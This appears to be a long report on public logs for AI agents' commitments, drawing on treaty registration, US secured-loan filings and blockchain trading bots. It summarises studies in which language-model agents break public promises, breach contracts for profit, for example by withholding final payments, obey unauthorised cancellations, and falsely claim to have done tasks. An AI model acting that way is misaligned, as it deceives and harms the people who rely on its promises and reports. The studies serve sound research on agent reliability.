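The seller also has to find the commitment credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through.

A manufacturer that receives a supplier's signed promise of 10,000 brackets stops looking for other suppliers. But a furniture maker may hold an identical promise for the same brackets and may have stopped looking too. While promises stay private, the supplier can promise the same stock twice, and each buyer has equally good evidence for its claim.

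AI agents could make conflicting commitments by accident. Two instances of a supplier's sales agent, with separate memories, could promise the same brackets to different buyers. Models also lose track of single promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that had promised to do small jobs for people in a team chat. With no instructions about cancellations, Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol failed to carry out 17%. Some of these failures came from one task whose request left out the text the agent was supposed to post.

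### What counts as a conflict

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by six parts: the debtor who owes something, the creditor who can claim it, the action, the condition that triggers it, the time allowed and the terms of release. For example, a supplier might owe a manufacturer 10,000 brackets by 30 April, once the manufacturer has paid a deposit, unless the manufacturer releases the supplier. To compare such entries, a log must also record what each one is about, such as "part 4110 in the supplier's main warehouse".

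A conflict is then a property of all the entries about one subject. Leave out the commitments that have expired and those that the creditor has released. The rest conflict if circumstances could arise in which the debtor is unable to keep all of them. For a fixed stock of K units and unconditional promises of q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ units, there is a conflict when

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ > K.

If promises are conditional, the sum includes only those whose conditions can hold at the same time. For example, a supplier can safely promise the same 10,000 units to one buyer if the price of steel rises and to another if it falls.

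Comparing entries only in pairs can miss conflicts. If a supplier with 15,000 units in stock promises 6,000 to each of three buyers, it can cover any two promises, which total 12,000 units, but not all three, which total 18,000.

The rule also needs a figure for K, the supplier's stock. The supplier, or preferably an independent warehouse, has to sign an entry stating that figure, and an overstated figure could hide a conflict. A supplier that promises more than its stock isn't always dishonest, since it may make more brackets before the delivery date. The rule therefore suits promises to deliver from existing stock, while promises of future production need another limit, such as the factory's monthly capacity.

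The log also needs a rule for releases, because a supplier that could sign its own release could remove any conflict by cancelling one of its promises. Wei and colleagues hold that only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or an agreed policy, can release a commitment. The larger models in their tests did not follow this rule without instructions. After a colleague without authority told the agent to drop a promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. One paragraph of instructions on who may cancel largely fixed this in both models. Smaller models more often made the opposite mistake and carried out promises that the creditor had cancelled. Having the agent keep its own ledger of promises stopped this in four of the five models the researchers tried it on.

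### 15,000 brackets and two buyers

Suppose the supplier has 15,000 brackets. Its sales agent promises 10,000 to the manufacturer on Monday and 10,000 to the furniture maker on Tuesday, so the supplier is 5,000 short.

| Arrangement | What the manufacturer can find | What the furniture maker can find |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Its own signed promise of 10,000 | Its own signed promise of 10,000 |
| A separate log for each buyer | 10,000 promised out of 15,000 | 10,000 promised out of 15,000 |
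| One shared log | 10,000 promised on Monday, 20,000 from Tuesday | 20,000 promised out of 15,000 |

Without a log, the buyers could discover the conflict by talking to each other, but neither knows the other exists. Separate logs make this slightly worse, because each buyer has an inclusion proof and a logged total that does not exceed the stock, and so has more reason to feel safe.

Certificate logs don't have this difficulty because a false certificate is wrong by itself. The owner of shop.example can recognise a false certificate for that domain in whichever log it appears. Each of the supplier's two promises is acceptable on its own, so someone has to compare them to find the conflict.

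The furniture maker can see the conflict in the shared log on Tuesday, before it accepts. The manufacturer checked on Monday, before there was one, and will learn of the conflict only if it checks again.

### Proving that no other promise exists

On Monday, the manufacturer wants proof that nobody else holds a promise for part 4110. As with revocations, there is no short proof that an entry is missing from an ordinary log. Entries are stored in order of arrival, so finding one takes a linear search, as *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out.

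Sorting the entries by subject lets the log operator prove that the log has no entry about a given subject. *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026) describes this method for a blockchain, whose software sorts the entries and builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list. To prove that there is no entry about part 4110, the operator could show that part 4107 is at position 41 and part 4112 is at position 42, so nothing can lie between them. The proof has to include the positions, or the operator could choose two entries further apart and hide one between them.

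A sorted list makes it hard to prove that the log operator has only added entries, because a new entry may belong in the middle. A log-backed map therefore uses two trees, a map for looking up entries and a log for recording how the map has changed.

The map is usually a sparse Merkle tree, which has a place for every possible SHA-256 output, 2²⁵⁶ in all. The hash of a subject's name determines the subject's place, and an unused place holds a standard empty value. Empty branches of the same size have the same hash, so the software doesn't need to store them. With a million subjects in the map, a proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

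For commitments, the map's entry for part 4110 could hold the stock figure and a list of all promises still in force. Each subject has exactly one entry, so a proof of that entry covers the whole list. If the list contains only the manufacturer's promise, the version of the map being checked contains no other promise still in force for that part.

The log operator could still remove the furniture maker's promise from the map before answering the manufacturer and put it back afterwards. The log is meant to expose this. According to *SoK* (2023), it records every signed root of the map, so readers can check that others have been shown the same one. If the log also holds every change to the map in order, anyone can replay the changes and compare the results with the signed roots, as *VAMS* (2018) explains in describing Trillian, Google's open-source software for such logs and maps. Replaying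 requires the whole log, so most buyers would leave it to monitors. Witnesses are also needed to catch an operator that gives each buyer a different log as well as a different map.

### Detecting a double promise and preventing one

The shared log shows on Tuesday that the supplier has promised more brackets than it can deliver. If delivery is due in April, the buyers have weeks to find 5,000 elsewhere, but if it is due on Wednesday, the log gives them little more than evidence for a claim.

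PeerReview, a 2007 system by Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel, detects computers on a network that give different accounts of their actions to different computers, and it does so without a shared log. Each computer keeps a chain of hashed entries covering the messages it sends and receives, and each message carries a signed hash of the chain so far. Recipients pass these hashes to witnesses assigned to the sender. Two signed hashes that cannot belong to the same chain prove that the sender kept two conflicting records.

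The supplier's agent could likewise send each buyer a signed hash of its complete list of promises. If it told both buyers that theirs was the first promise on the list, a witness holding both hashes could prove that it lied. PeerReview's witnesses also rerun the sender's software on the recorded messages to check whether the sender behaved correctly. This check would work poorly for an agent built on a language model, which may respond differently to the same message.

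Designers of digital money faced a similar choice, because anyone can copy a digital coin and spend it twice. In 1988, David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed a coin that shops could accept without contacting the bank. If a customer spent it twice, the two payments together revealed their identity, so the bank could pursue the customer afterwards. Bitcoin, proposed 20 years later, was designed to prevent the second payment from counting. Its users agree on a single order of payments in which only the first use of a coin is valid, and the recipient waits until the payment has its place in that order.

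A log could handle promises with the same running total that sellers would use to enforce a $50,000 grant. Once the log includes the promise, the buyer uses the map to add up everything promised under part 4110, and accepts only if the total is within the stock.

The manufacturer gets a total of 10,000 and accepts. The furniture maker gets 20,000, so its promise is void and the supplier can offer it at most 5,000.

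A promise must not count until the log has fixed its position. Operators of older certificate logs issue timestamps that commit them to adding an entry within 24 hours, which would leave up to a day in which two buyers could accept promises of the same stock. Entries in separate logs have no common order, so the operators would have to run an agreement protocol, as blockchains do. A simpler solution is for the stock entry to name the only log in which promises about that stock count.

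The log could also reject duplicate identifiers. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, uses a log in which each identifier may appear only once. When the log grows, a proof shows that none of the new identifiers was already in it. The supplier's warehouse could divide the stock into 15 lots of 1,000, each with an identifier. Ten lots would go to the manufacturer, leaving five, and the log operator could not add a second entry for any of those ten without failing the proof.

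Other designs prevent breaches by controlling what an agent can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes running an agent inside a program called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip with a budget of €2,000. The Airlock rejects a booking whose cost could exceed the budget, even if somebody has hijacked the agent. It also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it, without asking the family, once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted.

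Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the case of one agent under one contract. A supplier with 15,000 brackets in stock and contracts in two Airlocks could prove in each that it has enough to deliver 10,000, though it could not fill both orders from that stock. The double promise would be blocked only if one of the Airlocks controlled the stock or both had to consult the same log.

### How AI agents treat the promises they make

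Making promises public does little by itself to make today's models keep them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models a public promise in each of six simple games, such as one about how many fish to take from a shared lake, and then let them choose their actions privately. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. They had not chosen their promises, faced no penalty and played only one round, so the result is weak evidence of how a supplier would act if it expected to deal with the same buyers again.

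Agents also breach contracts they could easily keep. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over 11 simulated weeks, with instructions to maximise their own gain. Against a partner that kept the contract as long as they did, the models breached it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. It also removed much of their extra profit, so operators may not want to give such instructions.

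Enforcement made a larger difference in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in games where each player gains by letting the others down. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% without help. The average rose to 80% when they could propose and vote on contracts that automatically moved points between players according to what each did.

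A log would help the two buyers in the bracket example mainly if the supplier faced consequences once the conflict was discovered, such as losing a deposit or having buyers refuse to deal with it. Each of these experiments involved a single agreement or announcement, so none tested whether an agent would promise the same thing twice or whether a shared log would deter it.

### Unlogged side deals

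A supplier can log its promise to a manufacturer and make a conflicting one by email. The shared log then shows a total of 10,000, and the proof that no other entry exists is correct but does not reveal the emailed promise.

Buyers can respond by giving weight only to logged promises, just as some legal systems void unregistered promises or rank them below registered ones. The furniture maker would then know that an emailed promise ranks behind any logged one, and it would insist on a log entry. This rule protects the manufacturer's claim to the brackets, but the supplier could still ship them to the furniture maker first unless an independent warehouse refuses to release them.

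A side deal may also change a logged promise. Suppose the supplier buys special tools to make brackets that only the manufacturer can use. The manufacturer can then demand a lower price because the supplier can't sell the brackets to anyone else, a problem economists call hold-up. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an option contract that the parties could renegotiate did not protect the investor when both parties were AI agents, although it had raised investment in an experiment with people. An option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game, provided its price was in the right range.

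Such a clause needs a means of enforcement. A log could record the clause along with a rule that amendments count only if they are also logged, and third parties such as a bank or an arbitrator could apply that rule. The log cannot stop two parties from privately agreeing to ignore what they signed.

### Vague promises and hashed entries

A commitment such as "We will give your order priority" contains no quantity, so it cannot be added to other commitments. The rule for conflicts also fails if two entries use different names for the same item, such as "part 4110" and "8 mm steel brackets", because the names lead to different places in the map.

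One option is to let a language model interpret the wording. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether a negotiating agent has broken a commitment, and counts even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as a commitment if it is specific enough for a partner to rely on. These criteria may be fair for judging conduct, but two buyers could easily disagree about whether a sentence meets them.

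A log can instead refuse entries that lack a standard part number, quantity and date. Some evidence favours this approach. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of identical models on a board game in which neither could finish without the other's help. Both players finished in 79% of games when software turned their agreement into code and enforced it, in 61% with no contract, and in 46% when a model judged each move against the players' original conversation. The wording of the agreements does not fully explain the gap between the two kinds of contract, since both covered about as many squares. Players with contracts in ordinary language seem to have relied on them too much and made fewer of the extra trades they needed.

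A log can contain a genuine, specific promise that the agent has no way to keep. Tang and colleagues asked chat assistants for things such as a reminder the next day. When four small open-weight models had no tool that could act later, they wrongly promised the action or claimed to have done it in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged its own answers.

Hashing entries protects business secrets, but if the log holds only a hash of each promise, the furniture maker cannot see that the manufacturer's entry concerns the same part or add the quantities. The parties could leave the subject and quantity readable and hash the price and the buyer's name. If the quantities are secret too, the parties could use a method that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, which hides numbers in a form that others can still add up. The supplier could then prove that the hidden total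 is no more than 15,000 without revealing any single order.

### One supplier under several names

A supplier with a stock of 15,000 can register two domains, log the full stock under each, and promise 10,000 from each. Each domain's entries are consistent on their own, but the supplier has promised 20,000 in total. Chan and colleagues note that anonymity enables this kind of deception, known as a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several.

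Linking every agent to a legally registered company would make the attack harder, but companies can set up subsidiaries. Tying the subject to the goods is safer than tying it to the seller. If an independent warehouse assigns the lot numbers and signs the stock entry, the supplier doesn't gain more brackets to promise by using a second name. For goods that no outsider holds, such as next month's production or an agent's working time, buyers have to rely on the seller's identity or ask for a deposit.

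### The advantage of committing first

If the earliest promise wins, everyone has a reason to commit early. A furniture maker might reserve all 15,000 brackets in January to keep them from a competitor, then cancel in March. A non-refundable deposit and a short expiry date would make this expensive.

Bargaining raises a harder problem, because visible commitments can also serve as threats. The buyer in Schelling's example gained $4,000 by binding himself before the seller did. In a public log, the supplier could commit never to sell below $1.20 a bracket, and the manufacturer never to pay more than $1.00. If both hold firm, they lose a sale that would have suited both at $1.10. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could make high-stakes decisions impossible to reverse.

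A log could reduce the advantage by accepting only commitments that the other side has countersigned. This would exclude the supplier's price ultimatum, though the supplier could still publish it elsewhere. Economic theory gives some support for requiring consent. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that letting players promise payments unilaterally does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore have players accept a contract before it takes effect.

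Chan and colleagues mention assurance contracts, in which pledges take effect only if enough others join, as on the funding site Kickstarter, so nobody has to go first or gains by doing so. They suggest that AI agents running companies could use these contracts to promise not to build systems above a certain capability without safeguards.

Where the first entry wins, the log operator decides which entry is first. If two promises for the same brackets arrive within a second of each other, the operator can put a favoured buyer's promise ahead. Instead, the log could treat all promises that arrive within the same minute as simultaneous and divide the stock between them, which would give each of the two bracket buyers 7,500.

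## Treaty registration and public filing systems

Buyers who relied only on logged promises would have a reason to insist on a log entry. Similar rules already apply to governments, lenders and landowners, and differ mainly in what a party loses by not registering.

### Article 18 and the reaction against secret treaties

European governments made secret treaties before and during the First World War, some of which divided territory the signatories hoped to win. In November 1917, Russia's new Bolshevik government began publishing the copies it found in the state archives. Two months later, US President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace".

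The League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, made this demand a rule. Article 18 of its Covenant required members to register every new treaty with its Secretariat, which would publish it. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, traces the penalty for not registering to Wilson: "No such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered."

Governments soon found ways around Article 18. In 1920, France and Belgium registered the letters in which they approved a military agreement, but kept the agreement itself secret. Eric Drummond, the head of the Secretariat, concluded that he had to take the two governments' word that it broke no League rule. Readers of a log that holds only hashes would be in the same position. In August 1939, Britain and Poland published a promise to help each other against attack by a "European power". A secret protocol, made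 public only in 1945, specified that this meant Germany.

The penalty also proved hard to apply. In 1921, a committee of lawyers advised the League that a treaty exists once the parties have consented to it, and that a failure to register only suspends the duty to carry it out. The committee proposed a milder rule, under which nobody could rely on an unregistered treaty before the League's bodies. Defenders of Article 18 postponed the change, but the League's court later decided at least two disputes under unregistered treaties. According to Donaldson, those cases may have mattered little politically, because each treaty had at least one party outside the League and the League already knew the texts.

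### Article 102 and Qatar v Bahrain

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 requires members to register every treaty "as soon as possible", but the only penalty for not registering one is that its parties may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

This penalty has gaps. Donaldson points out that, on a literal reading, a state that never signed an unregistered treaty could rely on it before the Court, and a state that did sign could rely on it before an arbitrator or a national court. Persistent failure to register might in theory justify expelling a member from the UN, according to *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations*, but nobody has seriously considered it.

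The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia met in Doha and signed minutes stating that Qatar and Bahrain could take their territorial dispute to the Court after May 1991. Qatar applied to register the minutes in June 1991 and brought its case on 8 July. Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, partly on the ground that Qatar would have registered them sooner if it had thought they were a treaty.

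The Court rejected this argument. It held that late registration, or none at all, does not affect an agreement's validity, and that an unregistered agreement "remains no less binding upon the parties". It also refused to infer from the six-month delay that Qatar had not regarded the minutes as a treaty. It found by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes were an international agreement.

The case also involved letters that the King of Saudi Arabia had exchanged with the rulers of Qatar and Bahrain in 1987. Both states accepted that the letters were binding, but neither had registered them. Donaldson notes that the Court relied on the letters without mentioning that they were unregistered, and that it had referred to unregistered treaties in several earlier cases without mentioning Article 102.

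### How many treaties go unregistered

Nobody knows exactly how many treaties go unregistered, because there is no complete list of treaties to compare with the register. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017) reported more than 70,000 registrations since 1945, and about 1,400 a year over the previous decade. It concluded that a significant number of treaties in force were missing but could not determine how many. Donaldson puts the registration rate at about 50%, "judging very roughly" from the experience of researchers who compiled an index of the world's treaties. Donaldson adds that states register many treaties only after a significant delay, perhaps because they expect to need them before a UN body, but gives no figure.

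In 1965, the political scientist Peter Rohn wrote to the treaty officers of 28 countries asking how their national records differed from the UN's published series. *Canada in the United Nations Treaty Series* (Rohn 1966) lists replies from seven. Researchers need somebody else's records to estimate what a register lacks, and the governments with the largest gaps may be the least likely to supply them.

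Governments also disagree about which documents count as treaties. Donaldson found that the United States listed a 1961 exchange of letters on protecting classified information among its treaties in force, while Britain did not consider the letters legally binding.

Some gaps in registration have little to do with secrecy. The 2017 review suggests that governments may not know of the duty or may lack the staff to fulfil it. A second *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (United Nations, 2020) found that Western European and similar states submitted 61% of the treaties registered from 2009 to 2019, and African states 5%. The UN's own rules can also delay registration. Switzerland has tried to register all its new agreements since it joined the UN in 2002, but the Secretariat postponed many of them because they referred to older treaties that nobody had registered.

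### Notices of secured loans

Lenders have a stronger reason to file. Suppose the bracket supplier borrows money and offers its metal presses as collateral. The lender may seize and sell them if the supplier doesn't repay. The presses stay in the factory, so another lender who visits can't tell that the first lender already has a claim on them.

In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, deals with this through public notices. The lender files a short financing statement with a state office, naming the borrower and lender and describing the collateral. The loan contract, interest rate and amount owed can stay private. Anyone who finds the notice learns only that there may be a claim and has to ask the borrower about it. The borrower can require the lender to confirm the debt and the collateral, normally within 14 days.

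If two lenders claim the same collateral, priority generally goes to whichever first filed or "perfected" its claim. Perfecting a claim makes it enforceable against third parties. Lenders usually do this by filing, but they can also take possession of the goods.

Suppose Ash Bank is considering a loan to the supplier. On 2 March, with the supplier's permission, the bank files a notice covering the presses. On 9 March, Birch Bank lends the supplier $400,000 against the same presses and files its own notice that day. Ash Bank lends $300,000 on 16 March. The supplier later stops paying, and the presses sell for $500,000.

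Ash Bank gets its full $300,000 back, and Birch Bank gets the remaining $200,000. Ash Bank comes first although it lent a week later, and would even if it had known about Birch Bank's loan. If Birch Bank had searched the public index before it lent, it would have found Ash Bank's notice and could have asked Ash Bank to cancel it or accept second place.

The result depends on who files and when:

| Notices filed | Outside bankruptcy | If the supplier goes bankrupt |
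|---|---|---|
| Ash on 2 March, Birch on 9 March | Ash $300,000, Birch $200,000 | The same |
| Birch on 9 March, Ash on 17 March | Birch $400,000, Ash $100,000 | The same |
| Only Ash, on 2 March | Ash $300,000, Birch $200,000 | Ash $300,000; the other $200,000 goes to the general pool |
| None | Birch $400,000, Ash $100,000 | All $500,000 goes to the general pool |

A bank that hasn't filed still has a valid contract with the supplier. But if the supplier goes bankrupt, the bank has to share the general pool of money with other creditors who have no collateral, and it may recover only a few cents on the dollar.

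The rule has exceptions. For example, a seller who supplies a new press on credit can rank ahead of earlier lenders by filing within 20 days of delivery.

Filing offices index notices by the borrower's name, and a notice is ineffective if a spelling mistake keeps a search under the correct name from finding it. The rules for cancellations are just as strict. In 2008, lawyers ending a separate General Motors financing deal mistakenly included the notice for a $1.5 billion loan among the filings they cancelled. JPMorgan Chase, which acted for the lenders, approved the paperwork without noticing the mistake. General Motors went bankrupt the next year, and in 2015 a US appeals court held that the cancellation was effective because JPMorgan had authorised the filing, even though it never meant to give up the collateral.

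### False filings

A filing office checks that the form is complete and the fee is paid, but it doesn't investigate whether the debt exists. Followers of the "sovereign citizen" movement, who claim that ordinary law does not bind them, have harassed officials by filing claims for debts that don't exist. In Minnesota, a couple who had lost their home to foreclosure filed liens and other claims totalling more than $250 billion against the county sheriff and others. The sheriff learned of the claims against him when he tried to refinance his mortgage. A court sentenced the couple to 23 months in prison in 2013.

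Under Article 9, a notice has no legal effect unless the borrower authorised it. An unauthorised notice still appears when a bank searches the index, and the victim may have to explain it before getting a loan. The victim can demand a cancellation and, if the filer doesn't respond within 20 days, file one personally. The victim can also add a statement disputing the notice, but this doesn't remove it. The Code sets damages of $500 for an unauthorised filing, plus any actual loss, but this does little to deter someone who expects never to pay.

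States therefore added their own remedies. Some allow filing offices to reject notices that look fraudulent, or to remove them after a sworn complaint. Others offer victims a quick court procedure, and many have made false filing a crime. A 2008 federal law allows up to ten years in prison for filing false claims against federal judges and officials. Giving filing offices more discretion could also hurt honest lenders, who might lose their place in the order of priority if an office holds back a genuine notice for review.

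### Land registration

Land registers can go further than Article 9. In England and Wales, a buyer of registered land becomes its legal owner only when the Land Registry records the sale. Until then, a buyer who has paid has a claim against the seller but may lose the land to another buyer who registers first. The state also compensates people for losses caused by mistakes in the register, a guarantee that log operators don't offer.

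### What the penalties suggest for agents' commitments

| System | What people file | Effect of not filing |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | The treaty | Not binding, according to the text |
| United Nations | The treaty | Binding, but its parties can't invoke it before UN organs |
| US secured loans | A short notice | Binding on the borrower, but weak against other lenders and in bankruptcy |
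| Land in England and Wales | The transfer | No legal ownership passes |

The UN's treaty register compares well technically with the American system for filing notices of secured loans. It covers the whole world and offers full treaty texts in a searchable online database. The American filing offices are separate for each state, hold only brief notices and relied on paper for decades. Yet lenders file routinely, while governments may leave about half of their treaties unregistered.

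The penalty is probably a large part of the explanation, though not all of it. Lenders have money at stake and staff who do little besides file notices, whereas some foreign ministries are short of staff. But lenders hire those staff because they can lose their collateral if they don't file, and ministries have no such reason. A proper comparison would also need a count of unfiled loans, which is as hard to obtain as a count of unregistered treaties.

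A severe penalty is not enough, since Article 18 had the harshest one on paper and the League's court did not apply it. Article 9 works better partly because somebody always gains from a missing notice, such as a rival lender or a bankruptcy trustee, who will search for the gap and raise it in court. A log of agents' commitments would need people with a similar interest, such as the furniture maker in the bracket example, who gains if the manufacturer failed to log its claim.

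A log for agents could copy three features of Article 9.

An unlogged promise could still bind the two parties but rank behind logged ones. If it were void, as under Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant, a supplier could escape its own promise by not logging it.

Entries could be notices, with the manufacturer logging that it has a claim on part 4110 in the supplier's warehouse but not the quantity or price. The furniture maker would then ask the supplier how much stock was left and want the manufacturer's signed confirmation of the answer. A log of notices would reveal less than one that adds up quantities, but it could not detect a conflict by itself.

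A log could require the consent of the party that each entry burdens. It has an advantage over a filing office in doing this, because its software can require a supplier's signature on any claim against that supplier's stock. A stranger could then file a false claim only by stealing the supplier's key or registering an impostor under the supplier's name.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

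Lenders and governments act slowly enough for people to search, ask questions and wait for answers. A bank can reasonably take two weeks to confirm a debt, but an agent may want to buy brackets within seconds. If a million agents each made one commitment a day, a log would receive as many entries in under two hours as the UN registered in its first 72 years. Software would have to do all the searching and most of the asking, and with nobody reading the list first, an agent could cancel the wrong entry as easily as General Motors' lawyers did.

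Many promises also have no collateral. Ranking claims by date works for presses and brackets because several people want the same thing. If an agent promises to keep a customer's data confidential, there are no competing claims to rank. For such promises, a log could at most use a penalty like the UN's, for example if both sides agreed in advance that an arbitrator would ignore anything unlogged.

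Agents may also deal across borders, where no shared law determines which register counts. Article 9 settles this for American lenders by having them file in the state where the borrowing company is registered, or in Washington, DC, if the company is from a country without a comparable filing system. Lenders therefore know where to search, and American courts will respect the result. But if a German manufacturer and a Vietnamese supplier log a promise, a court in either country may give the date of the entry no weight against a third company that holds an unlogged promise for the same goods. The two parties can't fix this in their contract, because a contract does not normally reduce the rights of someone who never signed it. Legislators would have to make the date of a log entry count against third parties, or the third company would have to have accepted the log's rules beforehand.

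## Trading bots on fully public ledgers, and what publication exposes

The argument for public agent logs depends on publication doing little harm. Blockchain trading is a good place to check this, because automated programs have traded there for years and nearly everything they do is public. The record is also close to complete, since a trade takes effect only when the blockchain records it.

### What an observer can and cannot see

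Hyperliquid is the largest blockchain-based exchange for perpetual futures. A perpetual future is a bet on the price of an asset, such as bitcoin, that has no expiry date and that traders often make with borrowed money. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, puts the exchange's average volume in July 2026 at $6.6 billion a day. Hyperliquid typically adds a block every 68 milliseconds. Each block lists every new order, cancellation, rejected order and completed trade, with the wallet address of the account behind it.

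Anyone can look up an address without logging in. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026), a study of traders whom others copy, used Hyperliquid's public interface to collect each address's trades, orders, collateral payments and forced closures. The interface returns only about the latest 10,000 trades per address, so only people who collected a busy bot's trades as they happened have its full history.

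An address is a pseudonym. Zhai points out that one firm may control several wallets and that one wallet may pool several people's money. Part of a strategy may also happen off the public ledger, as when a bot buys on a blockchain and immediately sells on a private exchange.

The record of a trade doesn't show whether an AI model chose it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 user-funded vaults traded real money on the Base blockchain for 21 days. The language model Qwen3-235B made the decisions, but a trade chosen by a person or a simple script could look the same. The system called the model 7.5 million times, and a decision not to trade normally leaves no transaction. The same laboratory's later agents on Hyperliquid mostly traded play money at live prices, and those trades placed no real orders for outsiders to see. *Paper Agents,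 Paper Gains* (2026), which examines projects that offer AI agents as fund managers, says researchers still know little about how many of the projects' trading decisions people make by hand.

### Measuring the profits of bots that exploit transaction order

On the Ethereum blockchain, transactions traditionally wait in a public queue, the mempool, until somebody puts them into a block. Whoever builds the block chooses the order and usually favours transactions that pay higher fees. A bot can therefore see a pending purchase and pay a higher fee to buy first, which is called front-running. In a sandwich attack, the bot buys just before the victim and sells just after.

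Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and $2 million. It sets its prices so that

ETH held × dollars held = 2 billion

after every trade. A trader who spends $100,000 would normally receive 47.6 ETH. But if a bot spends $100,000 first, the bot gets the 47.6 ETH and the trader gets only 43.3. The bot then sells its ETH for $109,500, which gives it a profit of $9,500 before fees. Traders can protect themselves by setting the worst price they will accept.

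In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues measured a narrow class of bot profits on Ethereum. They counted only transactions that made several trades at once and gained in every asset involved, so they did not have to guess what a bot was trying to do. In one example from November 2018, a bot bought an obscure token and, in the same transaction, sold it to someone who had offered ten times the market rate, probably by mistake.

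Daian and colleagues estimated that such trades had earned at least $6 million by then. They also recorded bots outbidding one another on fees. In one contest, a bot raised its offer from 25.00 to 28.75 within 31 milliseconds, and its rival offered 28.81 55 milliseconds after that. They called profits from control over transaction order "miner extractable value". The usual term is now "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

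Later studies found larger sums. *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers found $18.41 million in front-running profits across more than 11 million Ethereum blocks. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19 major bot-running firms extracted $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025 through 7.2 million trades that exploited price differences between Ethereum and private exchanges. The three studies cover different strategies and periods, so their figures do not show how fast profits grew.

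Wu and colleagues could see only the Ethereum half of each trade. To estimate the other half, they calculated what each firm would have earned by selling at different moments, from one second before the block to ten seconds after it, and looked for when the firm's advantage peaked. The total therefore depends on assumptions that only the firms and the private exchanges could check.

### Tracing manipulation and ranking traders

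In March 2025, a trader on Hyperliquid bet about $4 million against a small token called JELLY and, through two other accounts, bet a similar amount that its price would rise. The trader then withdrew collateral from the losing bet, which left the exchange's shared fund holding that bet as the token's price soared. The companies that run the blockchain voted to close the market. The analysis firm Arkham used public records to link the three accounts and expose the scheme, but the records did not prevent it or reveal the trader's identity.

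Public records also show which accounts trade well. Zhai took orders that traders executed immediately and measured how far the price then moved in the trader's favour:

score = 10,000 × direction × (price after 10 seconds − price before) ÷ price before,

where direction is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. If bitcoin costs $100,000 just before a purchase and $100,021 ten seconds later, the order scores 2.1 basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

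Zhai ranked 2,314 wallets by their average scores for the first ten days of July 2026. This ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the ranking for the next ten days, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Zhai then added the live activity of the top 231 wallets to a standard forecast of price changes over the next second, which raised the share of variation explained from 10.88% to 12.31%. This gain was 1.6 times the largest gain from any of 200 comparison groups of similarly active wallets. The improvement is modest, but the forecast works without the owners' names as long as the wallets' addresses stay the same.

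Researchers can also study failures that a private platform might hide. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* selected accounts as they stood on 1 June 2025 and followed them until 30 April 2026, keeping in the sample those that collapsed. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) used Hyperliquid data to examine the wave of forced closures on 10 October 2025, when the total value of open positions fell from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion within hours. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that AI agents can trace wallets and detect unusual trading, which would also make it easier to watch a competitor.

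### Copying, hunting and a case for openness

Copying hurts a trader who has not finished buying. If a trader whose address has a good record spends $1 million on a token in ten purchases, people who copy the first purchase push up the price of the other nine.

Other traders can also profit by forcing publicly visible positions to close. A trader who borrows heavily has to put up collateral, and the exchange closes the position if losses use up too much of it. With 40 times leverage, the collateral is 2.5% of the position, so an adverse price move of less than 2.5% can trigger the closure. Anyone who can see a large bet against bitcoin can work out the price at which the exchange would close it. They can buy bitcoin until the price reaches that level, then sell to the exchange as it buys bitcoin to close the position.

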